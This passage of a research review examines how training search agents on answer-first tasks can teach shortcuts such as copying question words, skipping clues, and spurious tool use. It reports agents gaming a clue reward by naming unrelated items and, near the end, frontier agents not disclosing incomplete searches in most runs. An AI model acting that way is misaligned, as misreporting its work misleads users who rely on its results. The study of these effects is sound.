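2. Anyone who has those random numbers can rerun the program and confirm that it produces the same problem with the same label.
3. The random numbers are therefore a short proof of the label, whether it is "yes" or "no".
4. The generated problems therefore form a task that belongs to both NP and coNP. If the two classes are different, no NP-hard problem belongs to both, so the generated task must be easier than the original one. The generator must also miss some problems entirely.

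The proof assumes that NP and coNP are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the original problem is NP-hard and that the generator is fast and always labels correctly. The result applies to any such generator, whether or not it works backward. Problems that are easier in this sense can still be hard. Yehuda and colleagues construct an artificial problem for which the first digit of nearly every generated example reveals the label, but they say that other cases needn't be so extreme.

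They also trained a neural network to decide whether the results of one database query would always be included in the results of another. To create the training data, they labeled a small set of query pairs with a slow but reliable solver, then made 99 variations of each pair using rewrites that preserve the label. The network scored 94.2% on new pairs from the same process. Its accuracy was lower on the full set of 537 million possible pairs of a certain small size, where always answering "no" would have scored over 90%. It was lower still on a balanced set of the largest queries, although these may simply have been harder. The experiment is evidence that testing on generated data can be misleading, but the cause here was rewriting known examples, not starting from answers.

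The theorem doesn't directly apply to search agents because it requires a generator that produces both "yes" and "no" cases, and a backward-built search task always has an answer. Yehuda and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether fast generators can cover every "yes" case of every problem in NP.

Two years later, Charton, who had worked on the integration study, replied in *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022). Charton trained models to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. A model trained on the most obvious kind of random matrix scored between 0% and 39% on six other kinds. A model trained on matrices with a wider spread of eigenvalues scored 100% on all seven. Charton suggests that this "might stand as a counter-example" to Yehuda and colleagues' argument, because a model that generalizes this far might solve hard problems after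 training only on solvable ones.

Charton's result is evidence against the more pessimistic practical conclusion that a model can't go beyond its generator, but it isn't a counterexample to the theorem. Conventional software calculates eigenvalues quickly, so the theorem doesn't cover that problem. The theorem also limits only what a generator can produce, and Yehuda and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about what a network can learn.

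A model needed 3.6 million examples of the obvious kind of matrix to reach 99% accuracy on that kind, but only 2.4 million from one of the more varied sets. To repair the skew, developers may therefore do best with training data that is broader than the problems they want to solve.

### How a hidden answer can leak

A generator that can produce every solvable problem can still give away the answers. A well-known example comes from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause contains three literals, each of which is a variable or its negation. For example, "x or not-y or z" holds if at least one of its three literals is true.

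Developers of 3-SAT solvers need test formulas that definitely have a solution. The easy way to get them is to plant a solution by choosing the variables' values first and then adding random clauses that those values satisfy. Any formula with a solution could come from this process, because the program might have started with that solution.

For any three variables, there are eight ways to choose which to negate. Planting an answer rules out only the one in which all three literals disagree with that answer. Of the remaining seven, one has three literals that agree with the answer, three have two, and three have one. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 agreeing literals out of 21, or 4 in 7. Without the ban, it would be 12 out of 24, or half.

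A solver can exploit this without reasoning about the clauses. It counts how often each variable appears with and without a negation and chooses the more common version. This majority vote gives a variable's planted value about 71% of the time if the variable appears 15 times, and about 93% of the time if it appears 101 times. In *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) note that simple search methods quickly find the planted answer, especially when there are many clauses.

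Researchers have removed this bias in several ways:

- Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, plant an answer and its exact opposite. This bans two patterns, and the remaining six contain nine literals that agree with each answer and nine that disagree.
- Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues, in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems*, keep one planted answer but change how often each pattern occurs, so that the average pull toward the answer is zero.
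- Jia and colleagues choose a clause with t agreeing literals with probability proportional to qᵗ. At q = 0.618, agreeing and disagreeing literals are equally common. At lower values, a majority vote points away from the answer.
- Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, plant several answers at once. They prove limits on how well algorithms that only estimate averages over the clauses can distinguish the result from a random formula.

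Balancing the literals doesn't always make a formula hard. Barthel and colleagues found that a standard search program could still solve formulas with two opposite planted answers fairly quickly. In another of their balanced versions, every clause has one or three literals that agree with the planted answer. Because that number is always odd, a solver can turn the clauses into simple equations and find the answer with ordinary algebra. Ahmadi and colleagues' formulas have a similar weakness unless the developer adds noise.

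### How far the comparison with written questions holds

In planted formulas, which are built to fit a solution chosen in advance, that choice can leave a pattern even though nothing is copied, and removing one pattern may leave another. The same is probably true of written questions, since obfuscation hides names but not the writer's choice of facts.

The answer leaks differently in written questions, though. A formula may have thousands of clauses, so a solver can count literals in that one formula without any training. A written question has perhaps five or six clues, all supposed to point to the answer. An agent would need many questions to learn any giveaway pattern, such as a tendency for writers to choose obscure but easily searchable facts.

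The integration results are a closer match, because that model learned from many examples. But it had to produce the answer directly, whereas a search agent can look up evidence and correct a wrong expectation. Most search agents also start from language models that were trained on a lot of ordinary text, which might make them less likely to learn a false rule from the training tasks.

The bias is also harder to correct for in written questions. In 3-SAT, fully random formulas provide an exact standard, so researchers can calculate which probabilities cancel the bias. For search, the nearest equivalent is a collection of questions from people who don't know the answers, and such collections vary with who is asking and what they want to know.

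## How could training teach an agent to match surfaces?

Language models can already paste a question into a search box or break it into parts and search for each one. Training changes how often they do each. In imitation learning, the change depends on which trajectories the developer keeps. In reinforcement learning, it depends on which attempts get a higher reward than other attempts at the same question.

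### Imitation keeps whatever reached the answer

Developers usually keep only the trajectories that end in a right answer, which *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) calls "generate-and-filter". This removes failed trajectories but treats all successful ones alike.

One invented question asks for the hair color of the lean, athletic actor whom critics called the handsomest man in America. One trajectory might involve identifying the actor as John Wilkes Booth and then searching for his hair color. Another might involve searching for the whole question and finding the source paragraph at once, because it contains the same words. Both trajectories end with the answer "jet-black", so the agent learns to imitate both.

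Developers differ on how much a correct answer shows about the search behind it. *LongTraceRL* (2026) runs a search agent five times per question and keeps only the correct attempts. Because this filter checks only the answer, it does not ensure "goal-directed search behavior", as the paper claims it does. *HyperEyes* (2026) warns that correct attempts can include guesses from memory and useless actions, and it discards attempts with searches that add no information or with unsupported reasoning. *WebWatcher* (2025) uses GPT-4o to check every step for lucky guesses and drops trajectories with fewer than three tool calls. *Iris* (2026) keeps correct trajectories but skips poor turns during training, such as redundant searches, up to 10% of the turns.

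These checks would probably catch guessing more often than copying. A pasted query that retrieves the source paragraph adds a lot of information, and the reasoning that follows may be sound. The three-call minimum would remove a trajectory that stops right after the pasted query, but not one that continues with two more searches to confirm the answer.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, tried a filter that comes closer to the problem. They had GPT-4.1 label each query as either an investigation of a specific candidate or only a broad keyword search. They then ranked 80,000 trajectories, mainly by the share of candidate queries, with a smaller weight for changes of direction, and kept the top 10,000. On a subset of BrowseComp, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this selection did as well as or slightly better than one trained on all 80,000. It also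 kept more of its math ability, scoring 43.3% on a contest test, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on the full set. They didn't train a model on 10,000 random trajectories, so the benefit may have come partly from training on less data.

### One reward for the whole trajectory

For reinforcement learning, many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares an agent's attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

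Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt, including its reasoning, queries and answer, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This update excludes the search results because the agent didn't write them.

Suppose the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the attempts are right, the formula simplifies to

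- √((1 − p) ÷ p) for each right attempt
- −√(p ÷ (1 − p)) for each wrong attempt

With three right answers in eight attempts, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If two of the right attempts pasted in the question and the third reasoned its way to the answer, all three get 1.29. A careful attempt that found all the evidence but misread the last page gets −0.77, even for its good queries. A lucky answer to a hard question has a stronger effect, because a single right answer in eight attempts has an advantage of 2.65.

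When all the attempts earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, suggest that this is why an all-or-nothing reward worked worse than partial credit for their small model, which rarely got an answer exactly right. The rewards are also identical when an agent solves a question every time by copying, so an outcome reward then provides no pressure to solve it another way.

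Luck mostly averages out over thousands of questions, though, so an agent is likely to learn to copy only if copying works often enough on its training tasks.

### When copying pays: a toy calculation

Suppose an agent can either copy the question's words into its search or carefully decompose the question. Copying succeeds on 90% of high-overlap tasks and 10% of other tasks, while decomposition succeeds on 70% of both. These numbers are invented. If a share h of the training tasks have high overlap, the average rewards are

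copying: 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h

decomposition: 0.7

The two are equal when h is 0.75, so copying earns more when more than 75% of the tasks have high overlap, even though it fails on 90% of the others.

Dividing by the standard deviation lowers this threshold slightly. If the agent starts out copying in half its attempts, the standard deviation of rewards within a group is about 0.49 for low-overlap tasks and 0.40 for the others. Dividing by these numbers roughly doubles the penalty for copying on low-overlap tasks but multiplies the benefit on the others by 2.5, so the threshold falls to about 71%.

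The calculation also assumes that the agent uses one strategy for every task. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so an agent that could recognize high-overlap tasks could learn to copy on those and decompose the rest, whatever their share of the training set. Such an agent might do fine on ordinary questions if it recognized them as ordinary.

A developer can raise the share of high-overlap tasks without meaning to. Goel and colleagues kept a machine-written question only if Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer it from the 40 documents that BM25 ranked highest. Their agent also searched with BM25 and could hardly have learned from questions whose sources it couldn't find. But the filter probably favors questions that share words with their sources. Adding the filtered questions improved the agent's scores on three datasets it hadn't trained on, so the filter did no obvious harm, but those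 scores don't show how the agent worded its searches.

### Trying copying first

A real agent can use both methods, copying first and decomposing the question if that fails. The table shows what happens if the two methods succeed or fail independently.

| Strategy | High-overlap tasks | Other tasks | Average if half are high-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy only | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Decompose only | 70% | 70% | 70% |
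| Copy first, notice every failure | 97% | 73% | 85% |
| Copy first, miss 40% of failures | 94% | 48% | 71% |

If the agent always notices when copying has failed, copying first is a good strategy. It beats decomposition on both kinds of task, and its only harm is an occasional wasted search.

The last row is more worrying. The agent accepts a wrong answer in 40% of the cases where copying fails, perhaps because a page that repeats the question's words looks convincing. Its training average is slightly higher than that of an agent that always decomposes, so an outcome reward would favor it. But on tasks without much overlap, it succeeds only 48% of the time instead of 70%. In this example, the drop comes from trusting the result of the copied search, and it occurs even though only half the tasks have high overlap, well below the 75% threshold.

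### When searches carry a cost

Penalizing searches makes copying more attractive. Suppose copying takes one search, decomposition takes five, and each search reduces the reward by 0.02 of the reward for a right answer. The average rewards become 0.08 + 0.8h for copying and 0.6 for decomposition, so the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. The penalty also discourages an agent from checking an answer it has already found.

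Imitation can similarly favor short trajectories. HyperEyes kept the shortest successful trajectory for each question. *SlimSearcher* (2026) ranked correct trajectories by tool-call cost and length and kept the best, instead of choosing one at random. With the toy success rates, if half the tasks have high overlap and each question gets one attempt of each kind, copying would make up 38% of the training data when a correct trajectory is chosen at random and 59% when the shortest is always chosen.

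A length limit can discourage long searches even if the reward doesn't penalize them. Jayadas and colleagues capped each attempt at 8,192 tokens, and an attempt that hit the cap usually had no answer to score. In their longest run with a partial-credit reward, average tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question while accuracy rose. They suspect that the cap caused the drop, but they didn't train with a different cap to check. The drop also doesn't necessarily mean the agent learned a shortcut, since it may have stopped making unnecessary calls.

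### Agents that learned to search on a false cue

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Spurious Tool Use* that reinforcement learning can tie an agent's behavior to an irrelevant surface feature. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a web search tool and a Python interpreter, then trained it with GRPO and an outcome reward on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 math problems from the DeepMath dataset.

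In each training run, every question of one type carried one added cue. For factual questions, the cue was a fake source label ("WEB_INDEX_742"), a "REFERENCE" tag, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. For math problems, it was something associated with programming, such as the header of a code notebook.

Yang and colleagues tested the agents on pairs of questions that were identical except that one had the cue. The table shows how often agents searched the web on math problems, where searching is pointless. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems that the agents hadn't trained on.

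| Cue on factual questions in training | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

The largest increase in search rate was 39.2 percentage points. Among agents trained on the same questions without any cues, adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points, so the habit came from training. Someone looking only at answer scores could easily have missed it. The agent that searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the web-index label scored 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it.

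The programming cues had no comparable effect. They raised Python use on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and agents trained without cues had increases of up to 5.3. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent having learned to use search well but not Python. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the math problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

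They also swapped the cues to check whether the programming cues were too weak. Search-like cues on the math problems produced no clear increase in needless Python use. Programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. A shortcut therefore seems to form only when the agent is learning a skill and the cue fits that skill. With only two tools, though, some other difference between search and Python could explain the result.

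The shortcut also depended on how reliable the cue was. In another test of the answer-tag cue, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cued training questions that were factual. The increase in searching on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all of them were factual, 11.7 points at 80% and zero at 70%. The drop to zero falls near the toy calculation's 75% threshold only by coincidence, because that threshold comes from invented success rates.

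Penalizing unnecessary tool calls removed the habit. GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, judged whether a competent model would need each call to answer the question, and the agent lost 0.5 from its reward for each unnecessary one. After this training, adding a cue raised searching on math problems by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall. But these results cover only math problems, so they don't show whether the agent still searched enough on factual questions.

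The cues were artificial tags that looked the same in every question, whereas the words a question shares with its source differ each time. To exploit shared wording, an agent would have to learn something more general, such as searching for the question's rarest words. That might be harder to learn than responding to one tag, or it might be easier because models already tend to reuse a question's words. The experiment measured whether the agent searched, not how it worded its queries. The penalty for unnecessary calls probably wouldn't discourage copying, because a judge could reasonably decide that a factual question needs a search, however the agent words the query. The results also come from one small model, with a single training run per condition.

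### Skipped clues under an outcome reward

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied a shortcut that occurs in ordinary backward-built tasks. They trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on questions from DeepDive. They first trained the models to imitate 832 correct trajectories, then used reinforcement learning on 2,234 other questions.

One question describes a charity, a hospital, a city famous for its stone buildings, a bus depot and a highway, then asks who took over a scenic road beside a large international river in the early 1970s. After training with an outcome reward, the larger agent identified the road as the Thousand Islands Parkway in Canada and correctly answered that the St. Lawrence Parks Commission had taken it over. The last few clues were enough to find the answer. The agent considered Ottawa as the city and never identified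 the correct one, Kingston, Ontario.

This shortcut can fail on harder questions. Another question required the same agent to find the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped research a novel. The agent couldn't identify the spy, so it picked a well-known American columnist who writes spy novels and answered "American". The right answer was "Australian".

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to reward the agent for accounting for more of the clues. A language model first splits each question into single-fact statements, with placeholders for the unnamed people, places and things. After an attempt, another model reads the agent's final response and counts a clue as met if three conditions hold:

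- The response names everything that the clue refers to.
- The web pages it cites support the clue.
- The clue connects to the answer, directly or through other supported clues.

The reward is then

R = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × O × (C ÷ C_max)

where O is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the share of clues met, and C_max is the highest share in the group. If one right attempt meets all ten clues and another meets four, they earn 1.0 and 0.82. An outcome reward would have given both attempts 1.0. Wrong attempts still earn nothing.

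Tool calls fell early in training under both rewards, as the agents learned to avoid running out of space. They later rose steadily with the citation reward, but with the outcome reward they soon began falling again. Zhang and colleagues also examined BrowseComp questions that all versions of the larger agent had answered correctly, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't affect the comparison. These questions had 10.1 clues on average. The agent met 4.5 of them before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training with the outcome reward and 5.2 after training with the citation reward.

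The citation reward also led to more correct answers. The table shows the larger agent's accuracy on BrowseComp at the length limit used in reinforcement learning and at twice that limit.

| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Imitation, then citation reward | 17.9% | 24.8% |

On one benchmark, outcome training improved results at the shorter limit but slightly worsened them at the longer one. The agent may have learned to stop checking too early, although outcome training somewhat improved the larger agent's results at the longer limit on two of the other three benchmarks. The citation reward produced better results than the outcome reward on all four.

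The smaller agent's performance depended on how the reward handled clues. When the agent could earn credit for clues even after a wrong answer, its BrowseComp score at the longer limit was 13.3% instead of 17.5%. When clues didn't have to connect to the answer, the score was 15.1%, and the agent learned to collect credit by naming things that fit a clue but were unrelated to the answer.

The clue counts are weaker evidence of shortcuts than they look. They are based on the final response, so an agent gets no credit for a clue it checked but didn't mention. The citation reward also trains agents to report more clues. The fall in tool calls and the worked examples support the shortcut explanation, but Zhang and colleagues didn't count how often agents took shortcuts.

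Skipping clues is also different from surface matching. The citation reward depends on how well the final response is supported, regardless of the searches that came before it. An agent could paste the question into the search box, find the source document, and then look up and cite evidence for every clue. It would earn full credit, and its answer might be more reliable, but it wouldn't have learned to word searches any better.

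### Crediting individual searches

Other researchers reward the searches themselves. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a 3-billion-parameter agent trained only on final answers skipped searching, repeated a query or issued an invalid one in 23.36% of its trajectories. They then trained an agent by rewarding it first for finding search results that contained the answer, and then for answering correctly. The rate fell to 6.96%.

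In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave extra credit to the words of each query that retrieved new supporting evidence. This raised a small agent's average score across seven benchmarks from 51.25 to 54.34. When they shuffled the credit among different attempts at the same question, the score was only 52.22, so it mattered which search received the credit. Tao and colleagues reward a search by how much its results increase the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the right answer. Their method requires no labeled evidence.

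These methods could help with the careful attempt that misread its last page, because its good searches would earn credit despite the wrong answer. But they don't penalize copying. If a pasted question brings up the source document, that query earns credit because it retrieved the evidence and made the answer more predictable. On high-overlap tasks, an agent could therefore learn to copy sooner with more precise credit than with an outcome reward. This effect should be weaker on questions that need several searches in sequence, where a later query has to include a name the agent can learn only from an earlier result.

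## How do today's search agents word their searches?

If training teaches an agent to match surfaces, the habit should be visible in its search logs. The agent's first query would copy most of the question. If that query failed, the next would repeat it with small changes, and later queries would contain few new words from the pages the agent had read. Several recent studies of agents' queries provide evidence on these patterns, although none set out to study surface matching.

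### Why the signs are ambiguous

One way to measure copying is to count how much of a query comes from the question:

copied share = (content words of the query that appear in the question) ÷ (all content words of the query)

For the invented question about the hair color of the lean, athletic actor whom critics called the handsomest man in America, the query "handsomest man in America actor" has a copied share of 100%. A careful person might well type it too, because that phrase is the most distinctive clue. The query "John Wilkes Booth hair color" has a copied share of 40%, but an agent could write it only after identifying Booth. Heavy copying in a first query is therefore weak evidence of a bad habit. It would be more suspicious in later queries, after the agent had read a page that named Booth.

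The other signs have innocent explanations too. An agent may repeat a search to check something, or because its software rejected the first attempt. It may also take new words from its own knowledge instead of the search results, which can be a sensible way to test a guess.

### How much of the question agents copy

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. These products write their own search queries instead of pasting in the user's message. Nearly 80% of the messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. About 30% of the terms in an agent's first queries came from the user's latest message, and about 80% came from the conversation history.

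The agents took most of their search words from the user's request but left out much of it. They may have worked out what information was needed, or they may just have picked out the most unusual words. The study is good evidence of how commercial agents handle ordinary requests, but it doesn't show how they handle backward-built tasks, because people using a chatbot usually don't write their questions from a document that contains the answer.

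Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *A Picture of Agentic Search*. They logged the queries of two open agents, Search-R1 and AutoRefine, whose developers had trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. HotpotQA test questions averaged 15.7 words. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 wrote queries averaging about 8.4 words for them, and AutoRefine's averaged about 9.3, so both agents usually shortened the question considerably.

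The 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 kept more of the question's wording in its queries, which averaged about 13.6 words. But it searched fewer than 300 times for 7,405 questions, so it answered most of them without searching.

The questions in MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries, averaged 6.4 words, and the larger Search-R1 and AutoRefine models wrote queries averaging 6.2 to 6.4 words. These similar lengths don't show whether the agents copied the questions or reworded them, since a six-word question leaves little to cut. Across the datasets, however, words such as "what" and "who" were 25% to 50% less common in the agents' queries than in the original questions, so the agents did change some of the wording.

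Query length only roughly indicates what share is copied from the question. Pezzuti and colleagues published the original questions along with the queries, so anyone could calculate that share directly. Their analysis mostly concerns how an agent's queries relate to one another.

### How often agents repeat a search

In the largest study, *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.44 million search requests that other people's agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions and had a language model label how each query in a sample of sessions differed from the one before.

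About 32% of these steps were near-repeats. The two queries in such a pair had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.82, and the sets of documents they returned averaged 0.78. Near-repeats made up 34% of steps in fact-seeking sessions, but only 18% in sessions that required comparison or analysis. In the fact-seeking sessions, the share rose to about 43% by the ninth step.

Agents that keep rewording a failed query would likely produce this pattern. However, the logs don't show whether a search succeeded, so some repeats could be attempts to verify an answer. The logs also don't identify the agents, and because DeepResearchGym is a research tool, some of the traffic may have come from agents still in training. Ning and colleagues found that few requests resembled questions from four well-known benchmarks, but they didn't check common training sets such as Natural Questions.

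In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) found far fewer repeats in agents they ran themselves. They tested six models on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions from BrowseComp and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked which documents support each answer. All six agents used the same instructions, tools and dense retriever. The table shows how often a query was nearly identical to the previous one (a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85) and how often it had mostly new words (below 0.25).

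| Agent | Correct answers | Nearly identical queries | Mostly new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 5.0% | 46.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 1.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 0.4% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 0.3% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 0.8% | 70.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 47.5% |

The 5% and 32% figures differ partly because they use different definitions of a near-repeat. The near-repeats in the DeepResearchGym logs had an average similarity of 0.82, so many of them would have fallen below Liu and Zhu's cutoff. The agents and tasks also differed. Still, the results suggest that capable agents rarely respond to a failed search by repeating it in almost the same words.

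Agents that repeated themselves more tended to be less accurate, but six agents are too few to establish a relationship. When Liu and Zhu also compared agents on the same question, those that repeated themselves more were slightly less likely to find a document containing the answer. This link was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for overall differences between the agents, so repetition could be a symptom of a weak agent rather than a cause of its failures.

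Formatting errors can inflate an agent's measured repeat rate. Tongyi DeepResearch's rate at first appeared to be 4.8%, but most of those repeats occurred because the agent sent queries in a format that the test software rejected. Excluding rejected calls lowered the rate to 1.5%. Similar faults may have inflated the rate in the DeepResearchGym logs, but nobody can inspect those agents' software to check.

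Although the agents avoided repeating searches, between 77.5% and 93.6% of their searches, depending on the agent, found no new supporting documents. These figures overstate how much searching was wasted. Each question has, on average, about six documents marked as supporting, so an agent that searches 30 times will run out of new ones. A search that rules out a wrong candidate also counts as adding nothing new.

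The small agents that Pezzuti and colleagues logged, by contrast, tended to alternate between a substantially new query and an exact copy of an earlier one from the same run. They repeated queries less often on HotpotQA, which has the kind of question they had trained on, than on the other datasets. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that the ways the agents learned to reword queries may not carry over well to unfamiliar questions. That could be right, but HotpotQA questions also have several parts, so an agent has more to search for before it runs out of new queries.

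### Where new words come from

For the third sign, Ning and colleagues devised a measure called the context-driven term adoption rate. They counted a query word as new if the previous query didn't contain it, ignoring very common words, and calculated

adoption rate = (new words that appear in earlier search results) ÷ (all new words)

The logs didn't include the search results, so these were recovered by rerunning the queries on the same fixed collections. The average rate was 54%. It was 78% when an agent narrowed its search, 70% when it moved to another aspect of the topic, 53% when it broadened the search and 21% when it nearly repeated itself.

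Near-repeats score low partly because the measure gives zero to any step that adds no new words. These zeros also lower the overall average. The published figures imply that steps other than near-repeats averaged about 70%, and that average is itself lowered by zeros from steps that only deleted words.

A rate of 54% or 70% could mean that agents use what they read to choose their next search, but it could also be coincidence. Search results about Napoleon, for example, will contain "Italy", "Egypt" and many other words that an agent might have used anyway. Ning and colleagues also say that a high rate doesn't prove that the results caused the new wording. Comparing the new words with documents on the same topic that the agent hadn't seen would show how much of the match is chance.

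The measure could even count copying from the question as learning from the results. Suppose an agent searches for half of the user's question and then for the other half. The second query's words are new, and if the first search found a relevant page, it probably contains many of them. The adoption rate would then be high even though every word came from the question. The logs contain only the queries, not the users' questions, so Ning and colleagues couldn't check for this.

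Amani and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they had the whole conversation. They found that as a commercial agent continued searching, its queries contained more words from earlier results and became more specific, adding exact dates, places and names. A small but growing share of the words came from neither the conversation nor the results, so the model presumably supplied them.

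Search words from the model's own knowledge can be useful. One question in Liu and Zhu's test describes a US state through clues such as 2.1% population growth and a border with a region of a neighboring country. The state is Idaho, which makes the answer the mountain bluebird. Kimi K2.6 searched for one candidate capital after another, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and checked the clues until it reached Idaho. The agent worked through the problem in a sensible order, but its search might look poor if judged only by how many words it took from its reading.

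### Quotation marks and the tool used in training

Many search engines treat words in quotation marks as an exact phrase. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) counted how often agents used quotation marks. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query, which let them control whether the document was relevant, accurate and from a trustworthy-looking source. They gave 12 systems 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

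The agent SpiqaDR almost never used quotation marks. Rousseau and colleagues trained it to search a collection of scientific papers with a dense retriever, which has no exact-phrase command. ASearcher and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini used quotation marks much more often. GPT-5 nano used them in about 30% of queries when the documents were good and about 50% when all the documents were irrelevant.

The quotation marks couldn't trigger an exact-phrase search in this test, because it used no real search engine. The agents must have learned the habit earlier, plausibly from the tool they trained with. Rousseau and colleagues say SpiqaDR's behavior is consistent with its training.

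This explanation is open to doubt, though. The tested version of ASearcher was also the one for searching a local document collection rather than the web, yet it often used quotation marks. SpiqaDR may have been following the sample search in its instructions, a full sentence beginning "What is the role of RL". The systems also differ in size and in nearly every other aspect of their training. Rousseau and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

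Quotation marks don't necessarily mean surface matching either. An agent might quote a phrase from the question or a name it had just discovered, and the count includes both without separating them.

### Frontier agents that filtered documents by their words

The clearest case of capable agents relying on words instead of meaning comes from a different kind of task. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document in a collection that meets a condition, such as all medical papers that report a certain drug reaction. The ten collections contained about 4,700 to 291,000 documents each. The agents were GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex software, and Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. All three could write and run their own programs.

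In one task, each document contained a passage and a statement about it, and the agent had to find the documents whose passage contradicted the statement. GPT-6.1-Sol looked at 295 documents, then wrote rules based on negation, numbers, actions and dates. It applied the rules to all 290,956 documents, refined them several times and returned 3,260 documents. Of these, 2,057 were correct, but they made up 17.7% of the true answers. Nearly 99% of the documents never appeared in anything the model read.

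The collection included examples from SNLI and MultiNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues had found that words such as "nobody" and "no" often indicate a contradiction. This may be part of why GPT-6.1-Sol's negation rule worked. But the model could have thought of the rule without training on these datasets, since negation is an obvious thing to check when looking for contradictions.

On another task, GPT-6-Astra used a filter that resembles the overlap rule McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. The agent had to find claims refuted by their evidence, and it filtered out claims whose words also appeared in the evidence. One false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings. Because both ratings were in the evidence, the filter removed the claim. In that run, 269 of the 404 answers the agent missed never reached the model.

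The agents could judge the documents well, with average F1 scores of 93 to 94 on samples of 100 documents, so inability doesn't explain why they used these rules. Cost didn't force them to use the rules either. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program that had a cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna, read every document. The table shows averages for searches of half of each collection. Recall is the share of true answers that a system found, and precision is the share of its answers that were true.

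| System | Cost | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | $36 | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | $173 | 69.6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $317 | 81.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | $29 | 80.8% | 43.5% |

Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and had them read it. On three of the ten tasks, it used keywords to choose documents or excerpts. On a legal task, the keywords excluded most of the answers it missed, so no model read them. Keywords caused a smaller share of the misses on the task about drug reactions, where 196 of the 232 missed answers passed the keyword filter but the smaller model rated them too low.

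An agent might not tell the user that its search was incomplete. In 184 of 200 runs on half-size collections, the two OpenAI agents didn't acknowledge this in their final messages. Opus 5.5 said in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete, and mentioned some other limitation in another 27.

These filters are shortcuts, but they differ in two ways from the surface matching that might occur in backward-built tasks. They compared a claim with its evidence rather than a question with its source document, and the agents wrote them as programs instead of search queries. The study shows that frontier agents will match words when reading everything would take a lot of work, and that they can miss many true answers as a result. It doesn't show where this tendency comes from.

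### Maybe keyword search just works

An agent may search for words from the question because that is a good way to find things. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, tested how well a capable model can do on BrowseComp-Plus using BM25. Their agent, Pi-Serini, can search, look further down a ranked list and open documents. With GPT-5.5, it answered 83.1% of the questions correctly.

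With the older GPT-5, it scored 74.6%. Earlier agents had scored 58.3% using GPT-5 with BM25 keyword search and 73.0% using GPT-5 with a dense retriever. So keyword search can work much better than the earlier results suggested.

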